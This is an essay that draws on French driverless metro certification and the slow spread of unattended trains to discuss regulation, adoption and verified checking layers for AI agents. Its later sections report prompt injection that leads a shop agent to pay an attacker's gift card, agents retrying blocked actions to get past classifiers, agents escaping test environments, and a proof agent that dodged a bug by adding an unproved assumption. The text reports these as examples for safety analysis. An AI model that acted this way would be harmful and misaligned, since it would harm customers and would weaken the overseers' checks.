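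Whether a robotaxi passes could depend on which crash data it is compared with. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is slightly better than the 80% in the French formula. But its cars had about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, nearly six times the French target for the third row. Most of that gap probably arises because Waymo drives on dense city streets, while the French category includes quiet country roads, and because Waymo's count of minor injuries is fuller. STRMTG lets designers propose other crash data if they can justify them.

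A good average safety record would not be enough anyway. STRMTG requires designers to deal separately with any situation in which their system is especially dangerous, for instance by altering a junction or suspending service in bad weather. Such a rule would have applied to Waymo's trouble with school buses, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

### A careful driver, or the maker's word

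Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, as the French factor of 0.2 is also meant to do. The British wording is easier for the public to grasp, but the Act contains no crash rate, so officials still have to determine how often a careful and competent driver crashes. The British government also authorises the vehicles itself, a step that France dropped.

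American federal law does not require such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover little of what an automated driver does, and the regulator can seek a recall if a defect appears. Some states, including California, also require permits. This lighter approach let Waymo collect evidence that no French assessor could have demanded in advance, but it also left outsiders to find faults that an assessor might have caught, such as those involving school buses in Austin.

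### Frontier AI, stage by stage

The table sets the French procedures beside the position of frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Stage | French metro | French automated road service | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Standard list of accidents, whole line | The same approach, plus each route | Each company's safety framework |
| Comparison system | Metro with two years' service | Similar road system, or human drivers | None agreed |
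| Tolerable failure rate | For individual functions | Per kilometre, then by function | None agreed |
| Independent assessor | Approved or accredited | Approved by STRMTG | Chosen by the company; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Trial running | Trains without passengers | Tests before opening | Internal tests, sometimes a limited release |
| Permission to start | The state | The organiser of the service | The company |
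| After changes | New file if the safety case changes | The same, plus yearly audits | The company decides |

A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A framework partly serves as a hazard analysis, but the company chooses the dangers and sets the thresholds itself, whereas a metro builder starts from a list that others compiled from past accidents. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, so a company that checks its models against its own framework has not obtained certification.

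Some AI companies have recently agreed to give outside assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI has made agreements with METR and three other organisations, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators who work inside a company may well learn things that an assessor reading a safety file would miss. But they need the company's agreement to work there, and the company doesn't need their approval to release a model.

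Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. Its law is the first in any American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits resemble the yearly check on a French road service that is already running. They do not replace the kind of assessment done before a service opens, because a developer may release several models between audits.

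Finding a system to compare an AI model with is harder than supplying the missing paperwork. A human programmer might serve as the standard for a model that writes code, and a doctor for one that gives medical advice, but a general-purpose model does both and much else. The developer's previous model is more similar, but under the French rule it would need two years of service without revealing a safety defect, and developers often replace models sooner than that.

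French practice would also exclude some arguments an AI developer might want to make. One is that customers would otherwise use a competitor's more dangerous model, which is like a metro builder claiming credit for taking people out of cars. Another is that better medical advice for millions makes up for a slightly higher risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The metro guide forbids trading everyday harm against large-scale harm in this way. Under the road guide, which is less strict, designers should consider how acceptable society finds each kind of accident.

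A tolerable failure rate needs a unit and a definition of harm. Crashes per kilometre work for cars because people have recorded crashes and distance for decades. For an AI model, the unit might be a conversation, a task or a month of use by everyone, and each would give a different rate. The worst harms that frameworks address, such as help with a biological weapon, are too rare to have a usable historical rate. Under STRMTG's procedure for hazards without usable data, designers grade each hazard by its severity, how often the circumstances for it arise and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table then classes the risk as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. AI regulators could adopt something similar without false precision, but they would have to agree on the table first, and an outsider would have to check the grades.

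### Software that changes every month

Developers can reply that this kind of approval is far too slow. Line 1 took eight years from the board's decision to full conversion, and many AI products change every month. If an assessment took a year, the software it covered would no longer be in use when it was finished.

Delaying approval can also lead to injuries and deaths. Waymo drove roughly 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the rates in Waymo's own comparison, average human drivers would have had about 340 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo about 60. If people would otherwise have driven those miles themselves, a six-month wait for approval would have meant about 280 more injury crashes. The French rule would not count this reduction in Waymo's favor, because it ignores the benefit of drawing people away from ordinary cars. That protects the standard for later systems,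 but more people would be hurt on the road in the meantime.

The reply is weaker as an objection to the whole method, because French assessors do not start again after every change. An engineer only has to show that the change does not affect the safety assessment. With conventional metro software, the engineer can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a model may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the developer can rarely show that the old assessment still holds, and a quicker procedure would not solve this.

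One way round this is to approve the developer's process as well as the product. An assessor would examine how the company tests each version, when it withholds one and how it monitors those in use. Routine updates could then go ahead under that process, but changes beyond limits set in advance, such as giving a model control of new equipment, would need a new assessment. The yearly audits of French road services already work partly like this, and evaluators inside AI companies could run such checks continuously. However quickly assessors worked, though, they would still need an agreed failure rate or comparison system to decide whether a new version had passed.

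## Does the slow spread of driverless trains predict a slow spread of AI?

A technology that already works can spread slowly for reasons other than safety approval. Lille's metro began running trains without staff aboard in 1983, yet forty years later only 11% of the world's metro track was unattended. Cities now build many of their new lines without drivers but hardly ever convert old ones, so the metro is a good precedent mainly where an organisation has to fit AI into a system that is already running. The figures don't support the broader conclusion, drawn by some writers, that AI will spread slowly however capable it becomes.

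### The argument for delay

In Undark in 2018, the computer scientist Jesse Dunietz used the slow automation of trains to argue that cars and lorries might never become fully autonomous. Trains are much easier to automate than cars because they run on rails, and engineers were experimenting with automated subway and freight lines as early as 1962. More than fifty years later, most trains still had someone in the cab. Dunietz attributes this less to technology than to economics and politics, and thinks the same pressures could hold back cars and lorries.

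He argues that removing the crew saves little money when the crew is small compared with the load. Dale Lewis, formerly of the American freight railway CSX, told him that a train can take up to 300 lorry loads across the United States with seven two-person crews. If each crew works one shift, the train needs 14 person-shifts. If a lorry driver needs five shifts for the same journey, 300 lorries need 1,500. Automating the lorries would then save about a hundred times as much labour as automating the train.

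The political obstacles on Dunietz's list are liability, crew regulations and unions. A railway without drivers may have to take the whole blame for an accident. When diesel engines replaced steam, American unions kept the firemen, who had fed the boilers, in the cab for more than two decades.

Dunietz expected automation to gain ground first in taxis, local shuttles and long-distance trucking, and later in private cars. He was right about taxis, but Waymo's driverless miles also show that the pressures he described did not stop a determined company for long. His evidence from trains is mixed too, because obstacle detection on mainline trains is still unfinished. Metros are the better test of his argument because their driverless technology has worked for decades.

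A 2024 essay by someone in Switzerland who was puzzled that the trains there still had drivers extends the argument to advanced AI. It argues that even if somebody built a godlike AI and gave it away, this would not immediately lead to full automation, because many industries face little competition, employees resist and laws get in the way. The discussion below the essay raises an important exception, which is that an AI that could supply a company's whole product by itself would not have to wait for the company to adopt it.

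### New lines and old ones

The unattended share of the world's metro track rose from 6% in 2013 to 11% in 2023, according to UITP. The total includes every line built since the nineteenth century, so the share changes slowly even when many new lines are unattended. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, unattended track grew by about 1,000 km and all metro track by about 3,160 km. Unattended track made up just under a third of the growth, compared with about a tenth in the seven years before. In China, the unattended share of new urban rail has since passed half.

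Converting existing lines added very little unattended track. Paris line 1 is 17 km long, line 4 is 14 km, and Nuremberg's U2 and Lyon's line B total roughly 25 km. Together, these four lines made up about 2% of the unattended track in 2023. About 10,000 km of metro ran with staff aboard in 2013, and cities seem to have converted less than 1% of it over the next ten years.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If nobody converts an existing line, the unattended share after ten years is

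a − (a − s)/(1 + g)¹⁰

where s is the share at the start, a the share of new track that is unattended and g the yearly growth of the whole network. Metro track has grown by about 6% a year since 2010. Starting from 11%, if half of all new track is driverless, the share reaches only 28% after ten years. Even if every new line in the world were driverless, it would reach just 50%. A low share can therefore coexist with a strong preference for the new technology.

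Forecasters have misjudged the pace in both directions. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* gives a total that the world passed about two years early. In 2019, UITP predicted that the length would triple from 1,026 km at the end of 2018 to about 3,000 km by 2023, but it reached only 2,279 km. UITP also listed seven European cities with confirmed conversion projects. Among the listed projects, Paris line 4 and Lyon's line B have since become driverless, but London's Docklands Light Railway still has an attendant on every train.

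### Why cities keep their drivers

Converting a metro line to driverless operation is expensive. The conversion of Paris line 4 cost €480 million, according to Metro Rail Today, or about €34 million per kilometre. RATP had to do the work while the line carried passengers. Railway Gazette reports that the first four driverless trains joined the driven ones in September 2022, evenings and weekends became fully automatic in May 2023, and the last driver left that December. The investment can still pay off. A 2016 presentation from the Florence School of Regulation says line 1 pays back its cost within 15 years. A city can also spend less, as Lyon did on line B by fitting infrared barriers along the platform edges, which avoided the upkeep of platform doors.

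Equipment that lasts for decades limits when a city can sensibly convert to driverless trains. A city that has just bought trains with cabs has little reason to replace them early, and tunnels last even longer than trains. In 2012 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, promised the first driverless Underground trains within a decade, but in 2024 his successor confirmed there were no plans for any. The transport writer Christian Wolmar had argued that the old Tube tunnels have no escape routes beside the train, so staff would have to stay aboard to lead passengers out. If he is right, London would pay for a conversion but save much less on wages than Paris did.

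Toronto had neither excuse for keeping its drivers. Its Scarborough line opened in 1985 with the same technology as Vancouver's SkyTrain, and had a driver on every train until it closed in 2023. Miller (2024), in *Progress and Public Transit*, estimates that this required perhaps 27 drivers a day for almost forty years, and calls their contribution superfluous. He traces such choices to public transport's dependence on subsidy, which in his view distorts incentives throughout the system. No rival could open a cheaper line nearby, but a lack of competition can't be the whole explanation, because RATP had no competitors on lines 1 and 4 either and converted both to driverless operation.

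Unions have had a clear effect in New York, where Samuelsen says they have fought off automation. Trains on the L line can drive themselves between stations, but they still carry a driver and a conductor. When the operator tried running them with one person in 2005, an arbitrator ruled that this broke its agreement with the union. In Paris, the magazine *Capital* described an unwritten understanding, kept for thirty years, that management would automate only one line at a time. Neither case shows that unions can stop automation for good, and Paris is now preparing to convert a third line, line 13. The regional authority made that decision in 2022, and work is due to start in 2027, according to Railway News' *Siemens Automates Paris Metro Line 13 with GoA4* (2025).

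The law can delay the savings from driverless trains even where it permits them. Since 1964, American agencies that accept federal transit grants have had to protect individual employees from being left worse off. A 1976 federal report on train automation concluded that an agency could abolish a job only when the person holding it retired or left. Such an agency pays for the new equipment at once but saves on wages only gradually.

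### Washington and Los Angeles

Several of these causes slowed automation in Washington. Both trains in the 2009 collision near Fort Totten had drivers, and driven and driverless trains alike depend on equipment that detects the train ahead, so the accident was not evidence that trains need drivers. Yet the transit authority, WMATA, went back to manual driving for fifteen years, and the safety regulator, WMSC, then had to agree to automatic operation line by line, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

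WMATA now wants to go further, and its *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) starts with the Red Line, whose signalling is 43 years old on average. WMATA would need new signals even if it kept its drivers, and the signals alone would bring many of the benefits. The table shows how WMATA divides the expected gains.

| Expected gain | From new signalling alone | Added by full automation |
|---|---|---|
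| Capacity | 72% | 28% |
| Reliability | 55% | 45% |
| Efficiency | 16% | 84% |
| Safety | 5% | 95% |

The last row overstates the safety benefit of driverless operation, because most of the safety gain comes from platform doors, which lines with drivers can also have. A city that mainly wants more trains per hour can get most of that increase while keeping its drivers.

WMATA estimates that the project would cost $0.9 billion for signalling alone and $1.8 billion for full automation. Full automation would cut its running costs by up to $13 million a year and bring in up to $14 million in extra revenue. At that rate, WMATA would need decades to recover even the lower cost. The region would gain up to $93 million a year in time saved and deaths avoided. Counting these benefits, WMATA expects the signalling to pay for itself eight years after completion, and full automation to take three years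 longer. The project looks worthwhile for the region, but the authority would receive only about a quarter of the benefits.

In April 2026 the board backed the plan, and the six-year capital budget includes $913 million for it. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) authorises only spending on project development and an application for federal grants, and staff must return to the board before later stages. Raymond Jackson, who leads the local transit union, said in Fox 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains* that he had learned of the decision from the news.

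Trains could run without a worker in the cab in 2033 at the earliest, 57 years after the metro opened. Changing the stations' architecture may be the slowest part, because builders have to remove granite edges and flashing lights from the original design to install platform doors. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) identifies the doors as the part of the project that determines the length of the federal reviews, because they need approval on historic preservation and appearance. The new train control is unlikely to delay those reviews much. The control centre may be a more serious problem. An unattended line depends on traffic controllers and radio, and the safety regulator's audits in 2025 found that the metro had too few controllers and no reliable radio system.

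Los Angeles has chosen to build a new line, which is easier than converting an old one. McMurray reports that the planned subway under the Santa Monica Mountains would be driverless from the start, with platform doors and short, frequent trains. The city is not proposing to convert the older subway under the same mountains, which has drivers. The new line still needs an environmental review and money. Driverless operation doesn't guarantee that a line can cover its costs, since budget cuts are about to halt Jacksonville's driverless Skyway indefinitely.

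### A billion users, and a quarter of firms

Robotaxis overtook American transit partly because their makers had no existing system to convert and did not need agreement from taxi firms or drivers' unions. A company could start in one city and expand.

Chatbots spread faster still. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. The companies had to build enormous data centres, but users already had phones and internet connections. Each person could decide alone to try a chatbot for free and stop the next day, whereas a city council can't briefly try out a driverless metro.

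AI use is lower at work. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of surveyed companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same as before.

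These figures partly support the argument for delay. A weekly user may only have asked for a recipe, and reorganising a company takes longer than opening an account. But AI has still spread much faster than driverless trains, reaching a quarter of businesses within four years of ChatGPT's release, compared with 11% of metro track in four decades. Profit is also a poor measure of how far AI has spread, because if every translation agency uses AI and cuts its prices, customers gain but profits may not change. Similarly, WMATA would not receive most of the benefits of Washington's plan.

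### Which uses resemble a conversion?

The Swiss essay's three causes of delay are real, but their strength varies greatly between uses of AI. It depends largely on what an organisation has to replace and on whether a newcomer can serve its customers without its consent.

| Use | What has to change first | Can a newcomer go round the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a metro line | Signals, trains, often platform edges | No |
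| AI control of a power grid | Approved equipment in constant use | Hardly ever |
| AI handling claims at an old insurer | Old software and working procedures | Yes, a new insurer can |
| Robotaxi | The vehicle | Yes, with any permits required |
| Chatbot or coding assistant | Almost nothing | Yes |

A power grid is the closest match to a metro. It can't shut down while it is being automated, its equipment lasts for decades, and its customers can't switch to another grid. Grid operators might take many years to adopt an AI system that could run a grid safely, much as metros have with driverless trains. An insurer has old systems too, but a competitor can start with new ones and take its customers, so a slow insurer delays its own automation more than the industry's.

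Washington's figures suggest another pattern that may recur with AI. If an AI assistant provides most of the extra output while a person remains in charge, an employer has less reason to pay to remove that person. AI could then spread quickly through offices while jobs disappeared more slowly. This would not hold where wages are most of the cost, as in a taxi, or where waiting for a person delays the rest of the work.

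AI may also avoid some of the retrofitting that slowed the spread of driverless metros. Engineers have to rebuild a line because a driverless train can't use the driver's windscreen and levers. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking many actions itself, can often use the same screens and menus as an office worker, so a company may not need to replace its old software.

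## What do driverless metros imply for AI agents?

An agent that can use an office worker's screens and menus can make almost any mistake the worker could. A metro train can only speed up, brake, and open and close its doors, so its safety record is poor evidence that agents are safe. The train's design is a more useful precedent. Engineers never had to prove that automatic train operation drives well, because a simpler system, train protection, stops the train if it doesn't. Researchers are now building similar layers that check an agent's actions before they take effect. These layers work well for rules about facts a computer can look up, such as an account balance, but badly when the harm depends on what a text means or when the agent has tools whose effects nobody can list in advance.

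### Where a train and an agent differ

| Feature | Unattended metro train | AI agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Speed up, brake, work the doors | Almost anything software can do |
| Safety specification | Limits on position, speed and doors | Separate rules for each task, never complete |
| Surroundings | One closed track | Files, websites, other programs, people |
| Change | Years with the same software | New models every few months |
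| Adversaries | Mostly vandals | Anyone who can get text in front of it |
| Safe state | Nearly always standing still | Doing nothing, unless a task is half finished |

An AI agent with only a few kinds of action can still have an endless range of effects. Some agents do little except type commands, so their list of actions can look as short as a driverless train's, but a command can start a program that the agent has just written.

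The biggest difference between driverless metros and AI agents is how adversaries can affect them. A vandal can throw a chair onto the track but can't instruct the train to leave early. An agent has to read emails and web pages to do its work, and attackers can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that, while arranging an exchange, obeys a planted note and puts the price difference on an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. In the paper's tests of five fairly small language models, attacks succeeded 58% of the time when attackers instructed the agent directly and 22% of the time when they hid instructions in material it read.

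Agents have a better safe state than cars. An assistant that declines to send an email seldom endangers anyone, whereas a robotaxi that stops at a dark junction may block a fire engine. But an agent can lose this advantage halfway through a task. If the connection fails just after the agent orders a payment, retrying may pay the bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid.

### A "no collision" rule for an office assistant

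The main rule of train protection is that a train must not pass its limit. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can send emails and transfer money, and gives it three rules. It must not:

- send any recipient more than a fixed amount in one day;
- send anything after the user has withdrawn its access;
- email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.

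The payment rule is even easier to prove than the braking rule. Let S be the total that a recipient has received today, v the amount of the next transfer and C the daily cap. The software allows the transfer only if

S + v ≤ C

and then adds v to S. The total starts each day at zero, an allowed transfer keeps it within the cap, and a blocked transfer leaves it unchanged, so it never exceeds the cap. With a cap of €100 and €60 already sent, a transfer of €40 passes and one of €70 does not.

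Like the braking proof, this one has assumptions. Every transfer must go through the check, and the date must come from a clock that the agent can't change. Amounts can't be negative, because a "transfer" of −€50 would make room for further transfers. The rule may also be too weak. If an attacker tricks the assistant into paying €100 to each of fifty accounts, the assistant loses €5,000 without breaking the rule. A cap on the total would prevent this, but only if someone thinks to include it.

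Withdrawn access is simple, because the software only has to check a switch before it sends anything. Personal information is much harder to define. "The patient in room 12 can go home on Friday" contains no name, but a reader who knows the ward would know who the patient is. A learned classifier therefore has to judge each email, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the assistant sends 200 emails a day to people who are not on the list, and two of those emails contain personal information. If the classifier catches 95% of such emails and wrongly blocks 2% of the others, it blocks about four harmless emails a day and misses a harmful one about every ten days. Even the looser limit of SIL 4 requires dangerous failures to be more than 400,000 times rarer than that. A stricter setting would catch more harmful emails but also block more harmless ones.

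A blunter rule would forbid all emails to people who are not on the list, which a computer can check exactly without a classifier. Platform doors similarly keep everyone off the track without anyone having to predict who might fall. But passengers don't need to be on the track, while the assistant's user does need to write to new people, and the rule would block 198 harmless emails a day.

Even with all three rules in place, the assistant could still accept a ruinous contract or insult a customer. A train can hurt people in so few ways that French engineers work from a standard list of accidents, but nobody has such a list for office assistants.

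A checking layer also can't ensure that something happens. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent makes the payment, the layer can't determine whether the confirmation will come, and afterwards it is too late to block the payment. Likewise, train protection can keep a train from passing its limit but can't ensure that the train arrives.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

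Some researchers want much broader proofs than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI, because testers may miss what users or attackers later find. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's alternative has three parts, each with a counterpart on a metro with proved software.

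| Part | What it has to provide | Metro counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | Guaranteed braking, strongest acceleration, map of the line |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | No train passes its limit |
| Verifier | A proof, or a bound on the risk, that can be audited | Atelier B, and people for the harder proofs |

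The AI system itself can remain a mystery, as long as the verifier approves its output before it has any effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade a system's world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide. On their scales, Paris line 14 would score roughly 3 out of 5 for its world model, which experts wrote and checked but did not derive from the laws of physics. It would score about 3 out of 7 for its specification, which covers only a few properties, and 9 out of 10 for its verifier. A modest world model and specification are enough for line 14 because its builders closed the track, which removed most of what a better model would have to describe.

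### Is the metro a counterexample?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, objects that nobody has comparable proofs for complex physical systems. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof about the physical landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

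Driverless metros partly refute Dickson. A metro is a complex physical system, and the system-level proof for New York's line 7 covers more than software. But such a proof applies only to a model, as Dickson says, and it could not have stopped the crane from falling on the track in Taichung. The metro's engineers also built a track on which few things can happen, so they could describe that in mathematics instead of a city street. Nobody can build an equivalent of the track for most of the dangers Dickson has in mind, such as chatbots that misinform people.

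Dickson also thinks the plan's supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the plan doesn't depend on that, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Metro practice supports his point, since SIL 4 also allows some failures.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that under the plan, developers who have proved an AI system safe in a world model still have to convince others that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats matter.

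A formula in a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much depends on the match. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that someone has proved safe is actually safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. To guarantee a 99% chance, the model can be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps. Engineers can measure how well a train brakes, but it's hard to see how anyone would establish an error rate that low for a model of how people react to emails.

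Ammann, who helped write the original plan, replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that limit is still sound. The braking proof relies on a guaranteed deceleration in the same way. If measurements contradict the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids, and cites railways as an existing use, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

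In a comment below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood settings when asked whether the plan is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. He called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also wrote that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, but Line 14 is a counterexample, since it has proved software and still checks for hardware faults. His complaint about the shift in scope is stronger. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work people could specify precisely enough for such proofs, and the metro provides no evidence on that question.

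Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the plan, agrees that proofs about the inner workings of large language models are probably impractical. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, also below Ammann's post, he proposes that an AI system should supply a proof with each solution, and that a simple "gatekeeper" should check the proof before letting the solution affect the world. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. He also argues that engineers can design systems to make proofs possible. In a DNA synthesis machine, for instance, the gatekeeper could allow only sequences that a safety board had already approved, so it wouldn't need to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. Metro builders work this way too, and the approach has the same drawback here. The machine would be safer but couldn't make anything new until the board had approved it.

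### Proofs for cars, under assumptions

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim tries to show that proofs can also be useful outside closed settings. He would start with sensors with measured failure rates and basic software that has been proved. A learned system would drive, but simple, proved code would block any action that broke the published rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These rules require a car to keep a safe distance from others, respect the right of way and be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. A car that obeyed them could still be in a crash, but it wouldn't cause one if its sensors worked and everyone else behaved as the rules assume.

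One commenter objected that the proof depends mostly on this last condition, and that real pedestrians don't follow a model. Another expected that the proved code would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the car would need exactly the right level of uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He suggested adding "modulo assumptions" to the name of the field, and Manheim added the words to his title.

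Manheim's claim is narrow enough that most of this doesn't undermine it, but unlike train protection, his proved code depends on recognising objects. It relies on an unproved perception system to locate pedestrians, so if that system misses a child, the code lets the car drive on. A car's proved layer could therefore prevent bad decisions but not the effects of bad perception, which may be why the best evidence for robotaxis comes from their crash records.

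For an agent on a computer, the checking layer can often be more like train protection. For example, it can check in a database whether a customer owns an order, without relying on the agent.

### Train protection for agents

Sankar and colleagues built such a layer, called LeanGuard, for customer service agents. An agent acts through tools, such as a function that cancels an order. Whenever it tries to use one, LeanGuard intercepts the request, fetches the relevant facts from the company's records and applies rules written in Lean, a language for programs and for proofs that a computer can check. It allows the action only if

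- at least one rule permits it,
- it meets every requirement that applies,
- no rule forbids it, and
- none of these checks ends in an error.

Under the last condition, missing information stops the action, just as a loss of current applies a train's emergency brake. LeanGuard also records each action before carrying it out and does not repeat a single-use action whose outcome is unknown, which prevents the double payment described earlier. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making these decisions always agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the rules.

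LeanGuard's 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean, cover all 43 tools used by agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in roughly 1,400 test conversations without LeanGuard, and none with it. When LeanGuard's feedback identified the broken rule, the agents' task success rate fell from 73% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple checks improved both safety and success.

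The layer can also stay the same when the model behind the agent changes, and Sankar and colleagues used the same rules with all five models. This makes it somewhat easier to approve software that changes every month, because assessors would have to re-examine the layer only when the tools or the rules changed.

A second set of tests, with deliberate attacks, shows that strict rules can also block legitimate work. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58% to 6%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53% to 13%. The researchers' rules let the agents read records but not change them, so any task that required a change failed. For the telephone company, whose tasks rarely required a change, legitimate success stayed at 75% while attack success fell from 55% to 2%. A company would want rules that allow some changes and block others, and someone would have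 to write them for each kind of change.

A layer like this can protect people as train protection does only if every action that matters passes through it. This is easy to arrange when an agent has 43 tools with fixed meanings, and much harder when it has a shell, a general tool that runs any command. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a certain file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the layer can apply the rule exactly. With a shell, it can only approximate the rule, because there are countless ways to copy a file, including writing a new program to do it. LeanGuard blocks general tools like the shell, but programming agents can do little without them.

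The layer also has to keep a record of earlier steps. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that typical rules check only the current action, and that better rules help only if the log contains the information they need. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks where information came from, even when one agent passes it to another.

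An agent can cause harm without taking any action that a rule could catch. For example, it may give a patient a false diagnosis or overlook an allergy without using a tool. In Sankar and colleagues' medical tests, attacks of this kind still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time with LeanGuard in place.

The rules themselves can be wrong, as the motor controller's specification was in Yokohama. Language models drafted the rules from ordinary company policies for both LeanGuard and *Soteria* (2026), which also checks an agent's plan before it starts. People corrected LeanGuard's draft by hand, but its proofs would not reveal a rule they had missed.

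A train stays still once the emergency brake has stopped it, but an agent often tries again after being blocked. One model in Sankar and colleagues' tests made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. Retrying does no harm if the rule is exact, since a €70 transfer over the cap will fail every time, but it can get a harmful action past a fallible classifier. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful emails and the agent rewords a blocked email ten times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. For this reason, Ray warns that a classifier's error rates on recorded behaviour may not predict how well it works once it starts blocking an agent.

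Unlike a train, an agent might also attack the layer that applies the rules. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. A proved rule gives no protection if the agent can switch off the program that applies it, so the computer running that program must also be secure.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, proving the correctness of that much software would have cost too much for most purposes. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says proved software is rare partly because people have to write the proofs by hand.

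AI has changed this quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system. Its kernel, which controls memory, files and devices, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and exposed ten bugs in the kernel. Under the main theorem, for example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers power interruptions, several processors working at once and the machine code that the processors run.

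Whenever the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the whole proof within hours. If this works for larger programs, frequent updates will no longer be a good reason to skip proofs, at least for ordinary software. Proof repair would not help with the learned model inside an agent, because nobody can write down what that model should do in every case.

The theorem also covers a closed environment for untrusted programs. A user can run any program with certain functions blocked, and whatever the program does, it can't damage the kernel or change files it wasn't given. An AI agent could be such a program. This is about as close as software comes to the metro's fence, and it has the advantage of a proof. But the theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking information to another, and xv6 is tiny compared with the operating systems that companies use.

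People still had to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper, and they found the agents poor at choosing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. One agent got past a bug it hadn't noticed by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption. The whole proof also depends on the official model of the processor, which contained an error that was discovered only because part of the proof could not be completed.

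The most instructive mistake concerned power failures. For a time, the theorem that files survive a crash guaranteed nothing, because it assumed the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The proof was valid, so the proof checker accepted it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long project document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was finished.
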